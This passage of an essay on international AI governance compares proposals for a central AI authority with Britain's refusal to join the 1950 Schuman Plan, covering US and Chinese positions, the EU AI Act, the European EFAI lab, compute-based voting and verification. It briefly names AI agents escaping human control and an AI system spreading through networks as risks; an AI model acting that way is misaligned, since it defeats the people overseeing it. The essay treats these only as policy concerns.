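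The administration took this position to the G20, a forum of major economies, in September. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that the administration would press members not to create new bodies for AI oversight. A White House official explained the plan before a two-day meeting in North Carolina, the first in a series leading to the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were due to attend in person, and Elon Musk by video. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public safety.

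The G20 cannot compel its members, so it could not have created a binding regulator anyway. But Stan points out that governments cite its agreed language when they make national rules, so a sentence against international oversight could still have some effect. That week the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability. His warning shows that an existing international body can draw attention to a danger from AI, and it is evidence that some of the dangers cross borders.

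President Trump stated the American position most bluntly on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything that would control and stifle AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. He therefore accepted that AI posed some dangers, but not that an international body should deal with them.

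Trump's main reason is the race with China. He has repeatedly warned that wide-reaching international governance could hold the United States back. This objection is strong against rules that American companies would follow and Chinese companies would not, but weaker against rules that slow both countries equally, because these need not change who is ahead. To accept equal limits, the United States would have to believe that China was complying, which depends on how well inspectors could detect secret training. An American government might also refuse equal limits because it wanted to extend its lead, in which case no inspection system would change its mind.

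The administration prefers national arrangements for the risks it does recognise. The White House accord of September consists of voluntary national commitments, so it gives no international body a say over American companies.

### What China supports

In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety and said the technology should remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a policy dialogue in July, had already traced the contrast between Xi and Trump through that summer's meetings.

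The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and China suggested Shanghai as its seat. Basing it there would probably give China more influence over international standards. The organisation could share research and draft recommendations without the power to inspect a Chinese laboratory or overrule the Chinese government. Xi's call for human control does not bind China either, because it lets each government decide what such control requires.

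China is therefore more open than the United States to an international organisation for AI, though being open to one is a much smaller step than agreeing to obey it. Both countries have reason to want some cooperation. Hürriyet Daily News lists attacks on infrastructure, help with making biological weapons and AI agents that escape human control among the risks that concern both. But military use and mass surveillance could cause conflict between them, and a government would be especially reluctant to admit foreign inspectors in these areas.

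### The call for a global oversight body

Some twenty states called for a global AI oversight body on 21 September, shortly before a United Nations summit. Hallas (2026) reports in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that Germany and Canada joined the call and the United States abstained. It is uncertain whether Britain took part. Hallas compares the call to a proposal for a global AI body from Anthropic, an American AI company. At least one leading American developer has therefore supported a kind of institution that its government opposes.

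An "oversight" body might only publish assessments of new models, or it might inspect data centres or order companies to stop training. A state could support the call while expecting only assessments, so the number of supporters is a poor guide to how many would accept binding control. A treaty would also bind only the states that ratified it. If the United States and China stayed out, the body would have no direct authority over most frontier development.

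It could still affect American and Chinese companies if its members made access to their markets depend on its rules. The European Union already does something similar with its AI Act, which Stan cites as an example of what Washington is arguing against. The act applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models and can demand information from them, evaluate their models and fine them. No member government can veto its decisions.

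This is binding control by a common body, although it covers only part of the industry. The Act exempts AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and models that exist only for scientific research. Nor does it cover a model that an American company trains at home and never offers in Europe. The EU has therefore pooled control over what companies sell to Europeans, but has much less power over what they build elsewhere.

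### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris, together with the European Commission. It combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Of the six countries that founded the Coal and Steel Community, all but Belgium are taking part.

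The founders want Europe to depend less on American and Chinese technology. President Macron told the Paris conference that Europeans had no choice but to move faster and that they could win the race.

EFAI will be a non-profit, with €800 million promised by private partners over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding will exceed €1 billion and that the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027. The difference presumably comes from public contributions. If the whole sum also covers five years, EFAI will have a little over €200 million a year.

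Its governments are also contributing compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives a figure of 100 million GPU hours a year, GPUs being the chips that do most AI computing. This figure is less certain than the others, because AI agents wrote the article from a report in FrenchWeb and no person read it before publication. A year has 8,760 hours, so the allocation would keep this many chips running without a break:

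100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

That is a large amount for academic research but small for frontier AI. The American company xAI was running 100,000 GPUs in a single cluster in 2024, nearly nine times as many. Still, at a rental price of, say, $2 per GPU-hour, the computing time would be worth $200 million a year, almost as much as EFAI's cash funding.

EFAI may not need to match the largest companies at first. It plans to study new designs for AI systems, including models of how the physical world behaves, and researchers can test many of these ideas on a small scale. But to find out whether a new design is better than the leading systems, they would eventually have to train a large version of it. CFG, a European think tank, raised this problem in its analysis of an earlier Franco-German plan for a non-profit frontier laboratory. It cited estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that from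 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to afford frontier training. EFAI's initial funding just reaches that level, but it probably has to last five years and also pay for staff and other research.

EFAI probably grew out of that earlier plan, because the two have much in common. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the planned laboratory would also be non-profit and would work on physical AI and world models. Its backers hoped to attract leading researchers and help them found new companies. They had not yet settled its funding, location or leadership.

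EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Advisers can influence a research programme, but it matters more who decides when the founders disagree. If France wanted the computing time for language models and Germany wanted it for robotics, someone would have to divide it between them. A government that lost a vote on this would lose only some influence over a shared project. It would keep full control of its own AI policy, and companies such as Mistral, the French AI developer, would not have to follow EFAI's advice. EFAI's purpose is shared research, which does not require inspection or binding control.

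Companies also reached agreements at the Paris conference, involving much more money. According to Hürriyet Daily News, 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion. Mistral and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, will develop computing capacity in Europe, and several large manufacturers will set up joint centres for chip design. These projects may do more than EFAI to reduce European dependence, but the companies will run them and can presumably leave under the terms of their contracts.

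### Plans for wider membership

Other proposals would pool research among more countries. The 2025 *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* set out a plan for several states to build advanced AI together. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposed a European institution that would give leading researchers large resources and considerable freedom to build trustworthy AI. Its member states would control it, and Britain, Switzerland and Canada could take part as non-EU partners.

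A larger group could buy more compute and recruit from more universities, but it would also have more governments to satisfy. Cooperation is easier for CERN's member states because particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value. Members of a joint project on advanced AI would have to decide who could use the results, and whether a partner's companies could turn joint research into products that competed with other members' products. They would also have to agree on what to publish, since openness helps researchers check one another's work but could put a dangerous system in more hands.

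Britain has so far preferred voluntary cooperation. It held the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up a state institute to test frontier models that companies voluntarily give it access to. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation, and both the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain is not a founder of EFAI. Since leaving the EU, it has had no vote on the AI Act, but British companies must obey the Act when they offer AI models in the EU.

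## How far does the British case carry over to frontier AI?

Scholars who look to history for lessons about governing AI have mostly studied nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect, comes largely from private companies and changes quickly. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful. Researchers can borrow concepts from it, learn which methods failed, and see that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. They can also learn from working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

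This defence also applies to the Schuman Plan, which in some respects is closer to AI than the atomic bomb is. Coal and steel were commercial industries with military uses, and private companies made much of the steel. The parallels with 1950 below are inferences from the British record, except where a named author makes the same argument about AI.

### What carries over

A leading producer has a lot to lose from common rules. Cihon, Maas and Kemp write in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that the states leading AI development may be the most averse to global regulation. They add that talks on a new technology tend to be hard when a few states have much larger stakes in it than others, or when companies know much more about it than governments do.

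In 1950, though, British ministers cared less about commercial losses than about the future they believed Britain had outside a West European union. An American government that expects to win a race with China has a similar belief, and its lead in AI is larger than Britain's was in steel.

The complaint about unaccountable officials also carries over, as does the stronger underlying objection to being overruled. President Trump likewise opposes "globalist regulation" without making an exception for a regulator that answers to elected governments. Giving an AI authority a parliament would therefore probably not persuade the United States to join.

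American cabinet members would also have less accountability to defend, because none of them answers for what OpenAI or Anthropic decides to train, whereas British ministers answered for nationalised coal. The AI companies are more like the British steel industry before it was nationalised.

Leading states often prefer a looser arrangement. Cihon and colleagues cite the American-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which secured non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Some scholars think this helped by getting around a deadlock. Britain's association agreement of 1954 served a similar purpose. But Britain had to negotiate with an organisation that other countries ran, whereas the United States can start its own partnerships, such as Pax Silica, and choose whom to invite.

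### The rivals were both inside

Schuman wrote that any action "must in the first place concern" France and Germany. Both joined, so the plan could serve its main purpose without Britain.

The United States and China are the corresponding rivals in AI. A European pool without them can reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, but it cannot limit a race between two countries that have not joined. It might even make the race more dangerous if it produced a laboratory that nearly caught up with the leaders. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors pose particular dangers.

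American membership would solve only part of this problem. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The project would encourage China to join later, but the author assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. The paper lists racing or conflict with China among the possible drawbacks.

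The 1946 American plan for an atomic authority failed partly for this reason. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They add that rivals are unlikely to consider such a plan fair.

Schuman avoided this difficulty by offering West Germany equal status in place of the controls the occupying powers had imposed. The nearest equivalent for China might be an offer to replace American export controls on advanced chips with rules both countries helped to write. But West Germany was occupied and had few alternatives, whereas China can refuse and make more of its own chips.

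### No sponsor in Washington

The American government supported the Schuman Plan, but the countries that want pooled control of AI have no comparable sponsor.

Countries that try to build frontier AI without the United States may face active American opposition. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) describes how the EU, Canada and Australia might do it. He wrote it in June, just after the American government had used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. By his account, it acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and cut off its allies as a side effect.

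Leicht estimates that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years, several hundred times the European Future AI Initiative's initial funding. It would need about three million advanced chips, which Washington could refuse to export. In response, the coalition could threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that chipmakers depend on. Leicht also expects the United States to tempt individual members away, perhaps by offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls. He doubts that governments would pay for the project under present conditions.

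The Six faced nothing like this, so a European AI coalition would need stronger commitments between its members than the Six did. Leicht suggests that members hand over most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, in a form they could not take back if they left.

### Counting coal and counting compute

Inspectors can easily find mines and steelworks and measure what they produce. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute has some of the same advantages. Large data centres use a lot of power and are hard to hide, chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, and engineers can measure computing power. Very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps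 in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods it compares them with has between six and 59 manufacturers.

But governments know less about one another's compute than they knew about coal. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute.

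The same amount of compute also produces better AI each year. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400% a year and expects an expensive capability to become roughly ten times cheaper within about twelve months. An authority that limited training compute would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent the same capability. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute.

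An authority that had found a data centre would still need to find out whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main treaty proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough for this, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

Time is another difference. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The Schuman Plan took a little over 26 months, or 2.2 years, to go from a declaration to a treaty in force. At the current rate, quarterly sales of computing power would grow in that time by a factor of:

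2.5^2.2 ≈ 7.5

The Six also concluded their treaty unusually fast. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. British ministers could not foresee how a High Authority would affect coal and steel, which were familiar industries, and a government today would know much less about the systems an AI authority would regulate once its treaty took effect.

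Private ownership of AI companies is less of an obstacle than it may seem, since the High Authority could fine private steel companies. A greater difficulty is that a few companies hold much of the expertise in frontier AI, so an authority would have to recruit many of its experts from the firms it supervised. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) names undue industry influence as a risk for any such body, along with diplomacy moving more slowly than AI.

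### Who would control the votes?

The United States has a much larger share of AI compute than Britain had of Western Europe's coal and steel, which was roughly 42%. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The EU has roughly 5% of the world's compute capacity, according to CFG.

Suppose the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Canada set up an authority that could stop dangerous training runs. The table compares American influence under three voting rules with the influence Britain would have had as the seventh member of the Coal and Steel Community. It puts the American share at 72%, although that share would be somewhat higher if only these seven countries were counted.

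| Voting rule | Britain in the Community | The United States in an AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in proportion to output or compute | 42%, so it needs partners to win | 72%, so it wins alone, even if decisions need two thirds |
| One vote each | One vote in seven | One vote in seven |
| A majority of members, including one with at least 20% of the total | Cannot block alone, because West Germany also has 20% | Can block alone, because no other member has 20% |

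With proportional votes, Washington could stop a company in any of the other six member countries, but those six could not stop an American company without Washington's consent. With equal votes, four countries with little compute could close an American data centre. Neither side would have much reason to accept the rule that favoured the other.

The third rule is the main part of the one the Six used in their Council of Ministers. In AI, it would give only the United States a veto. This might overcome the American objection to being overruled. But the authority would be supranational for every member except the one with the most compute, and China would be unlikely to join on those terms.

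The members would also have to agree on what to count. According to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's figures (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Counting chips rather than computing power would nearly double China's share of the votes but still leave it below 20%.

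Making votes proportional to compute would also give the United States some control over other members' voting power, because its export controls on chips could slow their growth in compute. If the world's total compute grows to 2.5 times its size in a year and China adds none, China's share falls from 10% to 4%. Britain had no comparable control over French or German coal output.

A leading power has accepted weighted votes before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, which guaranteed it a veto.

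But for fourteen kinds of important decision, the Americans also needed members with another 12.5% of the votes, so they had to win over some Europeans. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for certain matters, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

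Forethought's proposal for AGI follows this model. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, Washington would need the support of at least five others, but the other eight together could not overrule it. This would give its allies more influence than simple proportional voting would. But Intelsat built a new system and did not regulate satellites its members already owned, so its success is weaker evidence that the United States would accept limits on existing companies.

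### Commitment before details

France had committed to a binding authority in advance, which helped the Six keep it because members with doubts could bargain only over checks on it. Cihon and colleagues describe the opposite approach in the 2015 Paris Agreement, where negotiators weakened the legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later left anyway. Countries that weaken an AI treaty to attract the United States could similarly end up with weak rules and without American membership.

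On the other hand, the Six could make their plan work without Britain. An AI treaty meant to prevent dangerous training would fail if a strict condition kept out the countries where most of that training happens. The British argument against accepting a principle before seeing its consequences is also stronger for a technology that changes so quickly. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than leaving governance divided among many bodies.

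Intelsat's founders compromised between these positions by making a temporary agreement first. The United States received favourable terms in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the United States had at most 40% of the votes and its company COMSAT gave up managing the system. Forethought's draft treaty likewise calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI's development, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

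A temporary agreement would have let British ministers in 1950 see the High Authority at work before committing themselves for fifty years. A temporary agreement on AGI would be riskier. The United States gave up its majority in the satellite organisation Intelsat when the interim terms were renegotiated, but a country that controlled the world's most capable AI might be strong enough to refuse.

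### An associate tier

Several proposals include a place for countries that do not become full members. Leicht would let them pay for access to the project's AI, though they would get less access than members and would not have full voting rights. Forethought proposes that the project give outside countries cheap but restricted access to its models, a share of its equity and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, if they stop training frontier models themselves.

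That condition makes Forethought's offer very different from Britain's association with the Coal and Steel Community. Britain only had to consult, which was acceptable because its steel production did not threaten the Six. But if an associate went on training dangerous AI, the danger would remain, so an associate tier for AI would need to include the most important safety rules. This tier could suit countries with no frontier companies, because they would give up little, but the United States would have to give up the freedom that makes staying out attractive.

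A looser tier limited to consultation might still be better than no contact. Britain's association led to limits on steel tariffs after three years, and an American associate could exchange warnings about dangerous AI behaviour. Even consultation would require some trust. Hatz cites Ding's research on nuclear safety, which found that countries could share the more complex safety technologies only through close technical cooperation, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

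In AI, as in 1950, special terms for one country might tempt others to ask for the same. Letting countries become associates without being bound by the rules would also make it easier for them to put off membership, particularly if they received most of the benefits.

### Accountability from the start

Britain had already refused to join when the Six agreed on ways to dismiss the High Authority and challenge its decisions. If Schuman had proposed these safeguards on 9 May, British ministers might still have refused, but they would have lost their most effective public argument. The founders of an AI authority could avoid Monnet's omission by stating from the start who appoints its officials, who can remove them and where a company can appeal.

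Forethought would add physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use a model unless two thirds agreed. These safeguards are meant to stop the American government from seizing the project once it succeeds. If they worked, they would protect members better than a vote of censure, because a government with sole control of the most capable AI might ignore a vote.

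But such checks slow decisions down. When the Council of Ministers refused the High Authority emergency powers over coal in 1959, governments still had time to try something else. If an AI system were spreading through computer networks, officials might have only hours to respond.

A treaty could let officials halt a training run at once but require ministers to confirm the order within, say, two weeks. A mistaken order would delay a company by at most two weeks, and a permanent ban would still need political approval. This would make the authority more accountable, but it would not satisfy a government that refused to let a foreign body stop its companies even for a day.

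### For and against a central AI authority

Belfield describes how international control could develop in stages. National regulators would first approve large training runs, and an international agency would then check that each country's system worked. Under a separate agreement, only countries that passed this check could import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to take part. Eventually, the United States and its allies might carry out frontier training in a joint project. Belfield thinks all this could take years or decades, and says the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms made large amounts of compute less important.

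Cihon and colleagues give a more general argument for a central body, which is that separate organisations can work against one another. An international agreement to protect the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. A powerful organisation can also influence decisions outside its field. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules.

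But a powerful AI authority could itself become dangerous. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, because its governing board would decide whose instructions the AGI followed. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and limiting controls to cases where governments have good reason to act before harm occurs.

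The High Authority never became the all-powerful body that Strachey described at Colchester. It depended on national governments, which kept their own police, armies and budgets. An AI authority that could only inspect data centres and stop training runs would also depend on governments, but one that owned the world's most capable AI might not. The argument about concentrated power is therefore much stronger against a joint project to build AGI than against an international regulator.

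Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to one run by the American government alone, because an international project would place more limits on any single country. Its main doubts are that such a project could be bureaucratic and make poor decisions, and that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less.

Ball favours private governance because he thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. Under his plan, the government would authorise several private bodies to set standards and certify AI companies. Companies that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Competition between the private bodies might reveal which rules worked best, but a company willing to risk lawsuits could stay out, and the plan would not restrain developers in other countries.

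The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes another option, in which private companies develop AGI under rules set by a government and investors from around the world can buy shares. This would spread the profits more widely without creating an international authority. But foreign shareholders would have little say over safety if the host government wrote the rules. A French investor in a British steel company in 1950 would have had a claim on its profits but no influence over British policy on steel exports.

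Cihon and colleagues take no general position on whether governance should be central or divided. They think a well-designed central body with a manageable task could be better than many separate ones, but would probably have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Countries could also negotiate separate treaties on narrower subjects, such as tests for autonomous weapons, and a leading power could accept some without accepting all. Britain similarly belonged to the OEEC and the Council of Europe but not to the Coal and Steel Community.
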